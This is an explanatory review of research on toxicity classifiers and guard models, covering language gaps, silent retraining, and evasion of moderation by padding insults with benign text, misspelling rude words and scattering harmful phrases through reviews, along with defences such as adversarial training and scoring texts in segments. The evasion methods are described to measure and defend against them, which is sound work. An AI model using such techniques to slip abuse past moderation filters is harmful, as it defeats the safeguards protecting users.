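
Newer guard models are built to cover more languages. In 2025, *PolyGuard* introduced one for 17 languages, and the Qwen3Guard models followed with 119. According to Sabadin and colleagues, developers trained both largely on machine translations of English safety data. Sabadin and colleagues' own test covered eleven languages and included both hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that resemble them. Native speakers wrote or checked the examples in each language.

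The last column of the table shows the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same examples. Sabadin and colleagues treat balanced accuracy as comparable with AUC.

| Language | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard AUC | Qwen3Guard (large) AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
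| Spanish | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Portuguese | 63.6% | 3.6% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Italian | 59.1% | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| French | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| German | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mandarin | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

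PolyGuard missed very little hate in most languages, but in every language it flagged most of the harmless examples that resembled hate. The examples were unusually hard, so it would flag a far smaller share of ordinary comments.

The languages with the lowest scores gained little from a larger model. From the small Qwen3Guard to the large one, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Adding a language to the training data isn't enough either, since PolyGuard's training included both Arabic and Hindi.

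### Hate speech from one day on Twitter

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used real tweets, which are less tidy than examples written for a test. They collected all public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022 and had native speakers label 540,000 of them. The language samples covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The researchers tested the best specialised classifier for each language, chosen from Perspective and several open models, as well as GPT-5.1, a general language model from OpenAI.

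No classifier could catch most of the hateful tweets in any of the eight languages without also flagging many that weren't hateful. Results were especially poor for the non-European languages. But classifiers also did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English had the most training data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

The specialised classifiers were more useful for ranking. On average, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, moderators who checked these top-scoring tweets would read roughly 22 for each hateful one they found. In a simulation, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic required at least ten times as many. This difference came partly from the number of tweets in each language and partly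 from how well the classifiers ranked them.

### Translated tests and native tests

To compare two languages fairly, researchers can translate content from one into the other, but Dan and colleagues warn that translation software can add, amplify or hide toxicity. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that machine translation removed context that AI models needed to recognise hateful memes, though memes also depend on images.

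Native speakers wrote the examples for the tests that Sabadin and colleagues used, which can make the examples more natural. But it also means that the Arabic examples differ from the English ones and might be harder. Arabic speakers labeled the Arabic examples with an accuracy of 0.86, about the same as Mandarin speakers on the Mandarin ones, yet PolyGuard's AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.77 in Mandarin. So the difficulty of the examples probably doesn't explain PolyGuard's lower AUC in Arabic.

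### Disagreement among annotators

The guard models matched the native speakers only in French, but that result reflects the examples more than the models. The annotators labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless French examples as hateful. Either the examples were poor or French speakers disagree with the people who wrote the test about what counts as hate. Either way, we can't learn much from the test about how well a model works in French.

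Standards also differ between countries. De Wynter and colleagues give the example of a question about the role of a monarch. The question is harmless in most places, but answers to it could offend people in Thailand, where criticising the royal family can be a crime. The researchers gave all their annotators the same set of values to consult when in doubt. This makes labels easier to compare across languages, but moves them away from the local opinion that a toxicity score is supposed to predict.

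### What averages hide

In Roy and colleagues' test, Russian and Portuguese had similar F1 scores (0.54 and 0.51) but very different errors. 54% of harmless comments in Portuguese were flagged, compared with 2% in Russian, where most of the abuse was not flagged.

Using one threshold for all languages can produce this kind of difference. Sabadin and colleagues also tested an open toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless examples was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of harmless examples and missed 54% of hateful ones in French, compared with 58% and 25% in Portuguese.

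Developers can show such differences by publishing both kinds of error for each language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which presents another multilingual guard model, includes results by language for this reason. Hartmann and colleagues want the same for any successor to Perspective.

Small samples can also create false gaps between languages. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 10% of texts in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 texts per language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. With 400 texts per language, the expected gap is 4.6 points.

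The same calculation weakens one of their conclusions. They say PolyGuard treats Arabic speakers badly because it flags more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language and also misses a lot of hate. But the false positive rate in Arabic was 12.3 points higher than in the language with the lowest rate, and they expected a gap of 12.6 points by chance. The evidence that PolyGuard misses more hate in some languages than in others is much stronger, because that gap was 39.3 points and they expected 12.7 by chance.

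### Could the differences be real?

A toxicity score is supposed to predict how readers will react, and readers of different languages may react differently to the same idea. A literal translation of a mild insult can be a serious one, and friends may swear at each other more freely in one language than in another. Conversations in one language may also be angrier, at least on a particular site in a particular month. Identical average scores across languages would therefore be a strange goal, and some of the gap between random tweets in German and in other European languages could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

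The translation test largely rules out one such explanation, that German speakers had nastier things to say about vaccines. Each translation expresses roughly the same opinion as the original, so a difference in opinions can't explain its lower score.

The translation software may have toned down the language, for example by leaving out swear words, but two results make this less likely to be the main cause of the gap. Nogara and colleagues found a similar gap when they translated Italian tweets into German. In Roy and colleagues' test, Perspective flagged more comments after translation into English in four of the five languages, so translation doesn't generally lower scores. However, that test used different translation software and didn't include German.

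The German wording may also be more offensive to German speakers than the English wording is to English speakers. Neither study tested this, and doing so would require having German speakers rate the original tweets and English speakers rate the translations, then comparing both sets of ratings with Perspective's scores. The higher scores for German Wikipedia articles and the thousands of identical scores suggest that much of the gap is an error.

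The right score for the Hindi swear word depends on the audience. Someone who doesn't know the word won't leave a discussion because of it, so 0.10 might be a fair prediction for a forum in Canada. The same score is plainly too low for an Indian news site, where most readers would understand the word. Perspective has no information about the readers, so it has to give both sites the same score.

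## Have newer models and versions become harder to mislead?

Newer models catch more ordinary abuse in more languages, and some are harder to evade with misspelled words. There is no good evidence yet that they handle added benign text better than the models they replaced.

To test whether a new version of a service is harder to mislead, researchers would need to send the same padded texts to the old and new versions and compare how far the scores fall. They can rarely do this, because companies withdraw old versions and sometimes replace a model without telling anyone. A new version may also score all text higher or lower, which changes how many padded messages get past a threshold even if padding lowers scores by the same amount.

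In an invented example, an old version scores an insult at 0.80, and padding it with benign text lowers the score to 0.65. The new version scores the same insult at 0.55, or 0.45 with the padding. Padding lowers the new version's score by less (0.10 instead of 0.15), but at a threshold of 0.5 the old version still flags the padded insult and the new one lets it through. A site could lower its threshold to compensate. Whether the upgrade helped would then depend on how many harmless comments the lower threshold flags.

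### The same prompts, two and a half years later

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentences from web pages, which came with Perspective's scores from 2020. Its creators split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation so that researchers could test whether a language model given the prompt would continue it abusively.

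When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% decrease, but by their counts it is 46%. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and only 232 gained it. The dataset originally included 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range, but by 2023 only 5,228 were left in the top quarter.

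After retraining, the average prompt score fell by 0.10, from 0.29 to 0.19. In the 2023 padding test, going from one cheerful word to sixteen lowered Perspective's score for a short insult by only about 0.05. Retraining can therefore change scores by more than the effect a padding test is meant to measure. Nobody asked people to judge the prompts again, so the older model may have been too strict or the newer one too lenient.

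One likely cause is Jigsaw's newer multilingual model, which it planned to adopt for English after early 2022. But scores also changed over much shorter periods. HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford researchers, ranked 37 language models by how often Perspective classified their output as toxic. HELM scored each model's output only once, when the model joined the benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although the text was unchanged.

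### Silent retraining and moving names

Silent retraining means changing the model behind a service without giving it a new version number or notifying users. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but told users it couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without warning. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest changes they measured.

Retraining a model partway through a robustness test can ruin the results. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 insults in March and the same insults padded with benign text in May, and the provider retrains the model in April. The measured drop in toxicity scores then combines the effect of padding with the effect of retraining.

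OpenAI does name its versions. It says a snapshot lets users "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behaviour stays the same. But it also offers aliases, names that point to whichever snapshot the company chooses. Its older moderation service had two, text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable. They gave very different scores in the 2023 padding test, so they presumably pointed to different models then. OpenAI's later documentation has both pointing to the same snapshot, text-moderation-007. Two papers could therefore report results for "text-moderation-stable" that come from different models.

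Hartmann and colleagues make the same complaint about the current alias, omni-moderation-latest, because OpenAI can change the model behind it. OpenAI apparently hasn't done so yet, since a document it published in June 2026 still gives the model as omni-moderation-2024-09-26, the version from the original release. Results obtained through the alias before June 2026 therefore very probably all concern one model. There is no comparable document for Perspective.

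### Perspective since 2017

The earliest published attack on Perspective came within weeks of its launch. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested nine insulting phrases on the service's demonstration website on 24 February 2017. The phrases scored between 79% and 91% as written, and all nine scored 20% or less after small changes to the spelling of the rude words.

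Hosseini and colleagues also added "not" to the same phrases, which usually reversed the meaning. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. Across the nine phrases, the added word lowered the score by 6 to 15 points. The 2017 model seems to have reacted mostly to individual rude words, so disguising those words could lower the score, but the words around them had little effect. The model may therefore have been fairly resistant to padding, but the researchers didn't test this. Negation was still a problem in 2026, when *Not-in-Perspective* proposed a way to shield Perspective from it.

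They also observed that most random or misspelled words scored 34% on the demonstration site. A year later, most of Gröndahl and colleagues' run-together insults scored about the same, 0.35 to 0.37, with "love" added, so "love" itself may have contributed almost nothing.

The lower success rate of a 2019 attack is weak evidence that Perspective had improved since 2017. *White-to-Black* (2019) altered individual characters in 136 toxic comments and sent them to Perspective, and 42% lost the "toxic" label, which at that time required a score above 0.7. In the 2017 test, all nine phrases had fallen well below that level. But the 2017 team could see Perspective's score after each attempt and keep trying until it fell. The 2019 attack was tuned to fool a different classifier and then tried on Perspective, which made success harder.

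*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that Perspective had "improved in leaps and bounds" in its first three years. The background to that judgement was Perspective's early false positives on comments that mentioned race, religion or gender, and a classifier can stop making that mistake without becoming harder to evade.

Jigsaw's 2022 model handled disguised spellings better, as described earlier. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote new test sentences to look for toxic language that such tools had previously missed, and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories. Neither their tests nor Jigsaw's covered padding, so nine years of research on Perspective include no before-and-after comparison of how it responds to added text.

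### OpenAI's moderation models

OpenAI launched its moderation service in 2022 with models that handled only text. On 26 September 2024 it introduced omni-moderation, which is built on the language model GPT-4o and also accepts images. OpenAI told developers in April 2025 that it would retire the older models, and it shut them down that October.

The published evidence for OpenAI's upgrade from text-moderation-007 to omni-moderation is mostly about languages. OpenAI reports that in an internal test of 40 languages, the new model scored 42% better overall, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, and improved in 98% of the languages. In Spanish, German, Vietnamese, Chinese and several other languages, it scored higher than the old model had in English.

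The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old result), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). The old model did poorly in all three languages. Since the measure can't exceed 1, the old result for Telugu must have been about 0.16 or lower, so the model can't have been much use for moderating that language. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the new Telugu result, which may still be well below the result for English.

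A model that is more accurate on ordinary text could be harder to mislead. If it scores an insult higher, padding has to lower the score further to bring it below a threshold. But the new model could also have learned more about which words are typical of harmless text, so adding those words could lower its scores more. OpenAI published no test of either model on padded messages.

The upgrade from text-moderation-007 to omni-moderation also changed what the scores mean. OpenAI says the new scores correspond more closely to the probability that a text violates its policies, and that they will be more consistent across future models. A threshold of 0.5 would then mean roughly the same thing on each later version, making those versions easier to compare. However, a threshold chosen for text-moderation-007 may not suit the new scores, which complicates comparisons between the old model and omni-moderation.

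OpenAI has not announced a successor to omni-moderation for text. Its current guide shows developers how to request moderation scores along with an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, a far newer language model. But the June 2026 document still describes a moderation model from 2024, with evaluations from the same year. A site that runs its chatbot on the newest language model may be checking the output with a classifier built on a much older one.

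### A padding test from 2024

*Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing old and new systems on plain padding. The 1,294 test texts were comments from one of Jigsaw's collections, half of them toxic and half harmless, with random harmless words added in front but otherwise unchanged. The table shows the share that each system labeled correctly.

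| System | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 86.6% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 89.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| ChatGPT | 88.6% | 50.0% |
| Detoxify, original version | 89.3% | 75.7% |
| Detoxify, multilingual version | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| ToxRoBERTa | 85.6% | 79.8% |
| ToxBERT | 75.7% | 75.1% |

On comments padded with benign text, the accuracy of Llama 3 and ChatGPT, the two general language models, fell to chance level. ToxBERT, a much smaller classifier, had been the least accurate on ordinary comments, but it lost less than one percentage point and was far more accurate than the larger models on padded ones.

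These figures probably exaggerate the effect of padding, because Kang and colleagues kept only altered texts that had fooled a detector, which left out padded comments that were easy to classify. This selection may also have lowered some systems' scores more than others'. Llama 3 scored between 31% and 43% on seven other kinds of altered text in the same study, which is worse than guessing and suggests that either the selection of texts or the handling of its answers lowered its scores.

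ChatGPT's score of exactly 50.0% is also suspicious. On a test that is half toxic and half harmless, a system gets that score by giving every text the same label. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT labeled all the padded comments harmless or all of them toxic, and the difference would matter a great deal to a moderator. Random words in front of a comment are also unusual, and different instructions might have produced different labels.

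Perspective's loss of 22 points is hard to reconcile with the 2023 test, in which adding more cheerful words hardly changed its score. If the whole loss came from the toxic comments, Perspective missed about 44 more out of every 100. The selection of texts explains some of the gap between the studies, and the position of the padding may explain more. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, so padding placed before a long comment pushes the end of the comment past that limit, while a three-word insult with padding after it is still scored in full.

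The results tables list OpenAI's system only as "OpenAI". The paper appeared about three months after omni-moderation, so the 81.1% could be for either omni-moderation or its predecessor.

### Harmful phrases hidden in reviews

In the largest recent study, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, Yang and colleagues tested thirteen systems. They hid short harmful phrases among the words of harmless reviews and changed how the phrases looked so that human readers would notice them. The table shows the share of hateful texts that nine of the systems detected against one fixed version of the attack.

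| System | Unaltered | Hidden in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 78% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 96% | 3% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 87% | 12% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 94% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 91% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 12% |

The newer general models detected nearly all the unaltered texts but lost almost all of that advantage when the phrases were hidden. People did much better in the user study, where 92% recognised the harmful content in this version of the attack, though they had been warned to expect it and were reading carefully.

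The percentages are consistent with a set of 68 hateful texts, so omni-moderation's 3% would be two texts and Azure's 12% would be eight. A gap of six texts could be partly luck. But the study also tested violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults, and the figures for all five categories appear to cover 400 texts, of which Azure detected 52 and omni-moderation 7. Azure's lead is therefore probably real, though it still missed 348 texts.

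None of this measures plain padding, because the attack scatters the harmful words through another text and changes how they look. In a control run by Yang and colleagues, mixing the harmful words into benign text without visual changes evaded Perspective 70% of the time, and adding the visual changes raised this to 99%. Benign text and rearrangement accounted for most of the evasion, but the control still broke up the harmful phrase, so it did not test padding alone either. A reader may not recognise an insult whose words are scattered through a hotel review, in which case a low toxicity score is reasonable.

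The 70% also lacks a baseline. Perspective missed 22% of the unaltered hateful texts in the table above, but the control used a different set, and the paper gives no miss rate for that set before mixing. Truncation may also have contributed to the 70%. Benign words in the control set outnumbered harmful ones by more than twenty to one, so a ten-word phrase would be surrounded by at least 200 words of review, or roughly 1,200 characters. If Perspective still scored only the first 501 characters, it left more than half of such a text unscored.

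Yang and colleagues also shortened the reviews to test whether the amount of benign text mattered. With the visual changes in place, the evasion rate stayed above 91% on both Perspective and Azure for every proportion they tried. Dilution therefore can't be the main explanation for those results, which is another reason not to use them to measure the effect of padding.

### Would a different threshold help?

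Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for the systems that return scores, then varied it for Perspective and Azure. They conclude that even the best threshold gave little protection. If the scores stay the same, a lower threshold can only flag more texts, so their statement that "lowering the decision threshold increases evasion rates" must be backwards.

Results in the paper's appendix confirm that raising the threshold normally lowers detection. An open classifier built on BERT detected 68.5% of unaltered harmful texts at a threshold of 0.5, 61.5% at 0.7 and 48.0% at 0.9. The intended point about Perspective and Azure was presumably that a lower threshold reduces evasion but also flags many more harmless texts, which lowers accuracy on a balanced set of toxic and benign sentences.

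In the same appendix, four open classifiers from the BERT family detected between 15% and 20% of the texts with hidden phrases, while Perspective detected about 1% of the same texts. This result counts against the expectation that newer systems are more robust. However, the paper doesn't report how many harmless reviews the four classifiers flagged, so some of their success may come from a tendency to flag anything unusual.

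### Older attacks on newer models

For comparison, Yang and colleagues tested all thirteen systems against three older automated attacks that alter the letters or words of a harmful text. These attacks were much less effective, and newer or larger models usually missed fewer texts.

The paper doesn't report what share of these texts each system missed before they were altered, but combining the detection rates for unaltered texts in the five categories of harm gives an estimate.

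| System | Missed, unaltered (estimate) | Missed under the three older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | not reported | 62–63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 46% | 38% |
| Perspective | 28% | 32–33% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 23% | 33–34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12% | 19–22% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | not reported | 10–13% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 8–10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 5–8% |

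Models that missed more unaltered texts also tended to miss more altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed far fewer texts of both kinds than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so most of its advantage seems to come from better detection in general, and only a small part from resisting the attacks. The attacks added roughly ten percentage points to Azure's miss rate and only a few to GPT-4o's. ShieldGemma 9B's miss rate under attack is lower than the estimate for unaltered texts. This can happen because the two tests apparently used different texts, as the percentages are consistent with 400 texts in one test and 249 in the other.

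The two ShieldGemma guard models come closest here to a controlled comparison of size, since they belong to the same family. The model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) missed 38% of the altered texts, while the one with 2 billion missed 62%. Without the smaller model's result on unaltered texts, though, this could again be a difference in general accuracy. The larger model also failed against the newer attack, detecting nothing in any category.

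The models within each Gemini and GPT pair differ in training data, design and probably size as well as age, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Omni-moderation is built on GPT-4o but missed about twice as many texts as GPT-4o did, so a site can't assume that a moderation service is as capable as the language model it comes from.

Both tables are also out of date. General language models have advanced a great deal since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and none of these studies tests one released in 2026. A current model asked to look for hidden abuse might do far better. Yang and colleagues also promised to notify the six vendors after their paper was accepted, so a hosted service may change in response without any visible sign.

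### How to test a new version

A sound comparison needs a fixed collection of harmful and harmless texts with human labels, in several lengths and languages. Testers should score every harmful text with and without padding, on the same day and in random order, so that an update during the test doesn't affect only one group. For each query, they should record the date, the exact model name, any declared language and the full score. With hosted services, sending some texts several times can also help, because a drop of 0.03 after padding doesn't show that the padding had an effect if scores for identical requests vary by 0.05.

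When Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores, they recorded the time of each query in place of a version number. They submitted 6.16 million texts between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and received scores for 95.7% of them. Most failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. Until the service closes at the end of December, a researcher with access could add benign text to a sample of those texts and score them. They would need to rescore the original texts at the same time, in case Jigsaw has retrained the model since the summer.

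For tests that continue for years, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a small, fixed set of control texts and rescoring it whenever testers add a new system. If the control scores have changed, testers should also rescore all the older results and add a warning to any they can't rescore, or remove them.

A comparison between versions is also fairer if each version's threshold is set to flag the same number of harmless texts than if all versions use the same threshold. In this invented example, a researcher tests 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and padding never makes a version flag a harmful text it had missed without the padding.

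| | Old version, threshold 0.5 | New version, threshold 0.5 | New version, threshold 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmful texts missed, no padding | 200 | 260 | 180 |
| Harmful texts missed, padded | 400 | 420 | 300 |
| Share of detected texts lost to padding | 200 ÷ 800 = 25% | 160 ÷ 740 = 22% | 120 ÷ 820 = 15% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the new version misses more padded texts than the old one, so it could fairly be called easier to evade. But it also flags fewer harmless texts. When the site lowers the threshold until both versions flag 50 harmless texts, the new version misses 100 fewer padded texts. The last row separates the texts missed because of padding from those each version would have missed anyway.

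Padding that worked against an old version may fail against a new one only because the provider trained on it. A tester should use several random samples of padding and also search for effective padding afresh on each version, with the same number of attempts each time. In Yang and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-4o missed at most 10% of texts under the three older attacks but about 96% of hateful texts under the new one.

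## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

The best-supported defence against padding is to score a text in pieces. A site can do this without the provider's help, but will flag more harmless texts. Retraining a classifier on padded examples works well against the kind of padding in the training data, but less well against other kinds. Translating comments into English before scoring them often helps with other languages, but not with all of them.

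### Training on padded examples

In adversarial training, developers add manipulated texts to the training data with their correct labels. If a classifier is trained on enough toxic comments followed by cheerful words, it should learn that the cheerful words don't make a comment harmless. The retrained classifier runs as fast as before, but developers have to make the examples and retrain it, and it may lose some accuracy on ordinary text.

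Berezin and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on padded comments, which raised its F1 on padded text to 0.82. Its F1 on clean text was also 0.82, slightly above the original 0.80. They then tested each retrained classifier on the kind of padding it hadn't seen. The table gives F1 for the toxic class, and the two results for unseen padding are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Training | Tested with 50 added words | Tested with 15 added sentences |
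|---|---|---|
| No padding | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Padded with words | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Padded with sentences | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Training on comments padded with words gave most of the benefit against comments padded with sentences. The resulting classifier had a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.68, so it missed about a third of the toxic comments. The classifier trained on comments padded with sentences had a recall of 0.93 on comments padded with words, but its precision was only 0.57, so more than four in ten of the comments it flagged were harmless. Its F1 was lower than that of the classifier with no defence.

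One possible reason is that the classifier learned to treat padding itself as a sign of toxicity, which could happen if developers pad only the toxic comments in the training data. Padding the harmless comments too prevents this. Berezin and colleagues trained some versions each way but don't say which produced the mismatched results. They conclude that each kind of padding needs its own defence model.

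Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, found a similar pattern outside moderation. They studied Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as how urgent a message is. They trained one version on short texts and another on both short texts and texts buried in office boilerplate. The second version was 27.6 percentage points more accurate on material it could read when the test texts were buried mostly in boilerplate. The gain fell to 13.2 points when the filler was encyclopedia-style sentences, and the second version did slightly worse than the first when the filler was texts from other tasks. A classifier trained to ignore one kind of filler may therefore still be misled by another.

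### Test examples that are no longer toxic

Automated attacks can produce huge numbers of training examples, but some are flawed. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) ran 25 attack methods that misspell words or replace them with similar ones, and collected 936,742 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 and judged only 88.5% toxic and 79.6% natural enough for a person to have written. One attack had changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks". A classifier that labels the new text harmless is right, but the attack would still be counted as successful.

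Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, which made up about half of the collection, and then texts that had bad grammar, had unnatural wording or were no longer toxic. This left 264,672 texts, and annotators judged 94.2% of a sample of them to be toxic. The team then retrained two classifiers, adding either altered toxic texts alone or a balanced mix of altered toxic and altered harmless texts.

| Classifier and training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
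|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, ordinary comments | 75% | 56% | 0.81 |
| With altered toxic texts | 15% | 75% | 0.80 |
| With a balanced mix | 16% | 53% | 0.82 |
| Detoxify, ordinary comments | 54% | 2% | 0.84 |
| With altered toxic texts | 23% | 23% | 0.83 |
| With a balanced mix | 23% | 4% | 0.82 |

Training on toxic examples alone made both classifiers much better at catching altered abuse but also much more likely to flag altered harmless text. The balanced mix kept nearly all of the improvement and removed most or all of the extra false positives. F1 on ordinary comments hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase in false positives.

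The false positive rates look high partly because Zhu and colleagues chose harmless texts that had already fooled a classifier. The two classifiers also seem to have been tested on different texts. DistilBERT's percentages are consistent with a set of 1,575 texts based on Wikipedia comments, and Detoxify's with a set of 126 based on tweets, so Detoxify's 4% would be five texts. In a separate test, the standard Detoxify model flagged 81% of the Wikipedia-based texts.

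Filtering the examples mattered less for training than for testing. DistilBERT missed 16.6% of the altered toxic texts after training on unfiltered examples and 14.6% after training on filtered ones. The training and test texts came from the same 25 methods, although the paper describes the gains as robustness to "unseen attacks". None of those methods adds padding, so the results don't show how well adversarial training handles added text, but they do show what it can do in general and how to limit its side effects.

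### Scoring a text in pieces

Padding works by changing the score of the whole text, so a site can score smaller parts instead:

1. Split the text into segments, either sentences or windows of a fixed length that overlap.
2. Score each segment separately.
3. Keep the highest score.
4. Flag the text if that score is above the threshold.

If an insult scores 0.90 and three friendly sentences score 0.05 each, taking the highest score gives 0.90, however many friendly sentences follow. An average would fall as friendly text was added. *Not-in-Perspective*, which tries to correct Perspective's handling of negation, also scores segments separately but averages the scores, weighted by word count. A three-word insult at 0.90 with nine words of padding at 0.05 would then score 0.26.

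*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) used this method to measure toxicity in peer review comments. It split any text of more than 510 tokens into windows of 510, each starting 256 tokens after the last, and kept the highest score from any window. Any passage of up to 255 tokens therefore appears whole in at least one window. A text of 2,000 tokens needs seven windows, and because they overlap, the classifier processes about 3,500 tokens in total.

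Windows of that size solve truncation because the classifier reads the whole text. They do little about dilution in short comments, since an insult and a hundred words of padding fit in a single window. Separating the insult from the padding requires windows about as short as the insult.

The two tests in *LongGuard* provide the strongest evidence that separation helps. When neutral Wikipedia text surrounded the unsafe passages, 13 guard models detected an average of 76% of them in 256-word texts but only 25% in texts of about 32,000 words. These averages use the strict setting for models that have both a strict and a loose one. When repeated unsafe passages replaced the neutral text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution caused most of the loss. The table shows results for some of the models.

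| Guard model | Unsafe detected, 256 words | About 4,000 words | About 32,000 words | Harmless flagged, 256 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 57% | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0% | 16% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were about equally good on short texts, but only one of them was still useful on long ones. Switching models can therefore be a defence, but tests on short texts won't show which model to choose.

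For six of the models, the researchers also removed everything except the unsafe passage, which raised detection from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random neutral text instead lowered detection to 24%, so the gain came from isolating the passage and not from shortening the input. In real use, the location of the unsafe passage is unknown, so 70% is roughly the most that splitting the text could achieve with these models. Scoring texts in chunks, with settings based on length and whether the text was a prompt or a reply, improved the six models' average result by 22% across five benchmarks.

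Dilution also makes longer harmful passages harder to detect. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), mixing harmful passages that averaged about 300 tokens with longer harmless text lowered the detection rate of four safeguards by at least 25 percentage points.

Khan and T tested scanning long texts in windows with a model that otherwise cuts off the end. Scanning raised the released model's accuracy by 11.9 points but required six to eleven runs per text instead of one. It also worked better than increasing the model's input limit fourfold, except in the version trained on long documents. The model's confidence was no lower when it had missed the relevant passage, so a site can't use low confidence to decide which texts to scan.

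### More segments mean more false positives

Each extra segment gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and that its errors on different segments are independent. A harmless text with 20 segments passes only if the classifier gets all 20 right, which has a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 0.818. The site therefore flags about 18% of such texts.

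| Segments in the text | Harmless texts flagged at 1% per segment | Rate per segment that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |

A classifier's errors on segments of the same text aren't fully independent. Someone writing about a crime novel may use violent words in every paragraph, and the classifier will tend to get all those segments right or all wrong. If the error rate per segment is 1%, the chance of at least one error in 20 segments could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, so the 18% that independence gives is close to the worst case. But short segments have less context than whole comments, so the error rate per segment may be above 1%.

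A site can raise the threshold for segments until the overall rate of false flags is acceptable again, but it will then miss more harmful segments. If it doesn't raise the threshold, people who write long comments will be wrongly flagged most often. The best way to choose the threshold is to run harmless comments of various lengths through the whole procedure and count how many it flags.

### Meaning that spans two segments

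Splitting also removes context that the classifier needs. "He called me a worthless idiot" looks worse alone than in a complaint that continues "Please ban him". A threat can look milder when it is split, because "I know where you park" and "Check your brakes tomorrow" are each fairly ordinary but frightening together.

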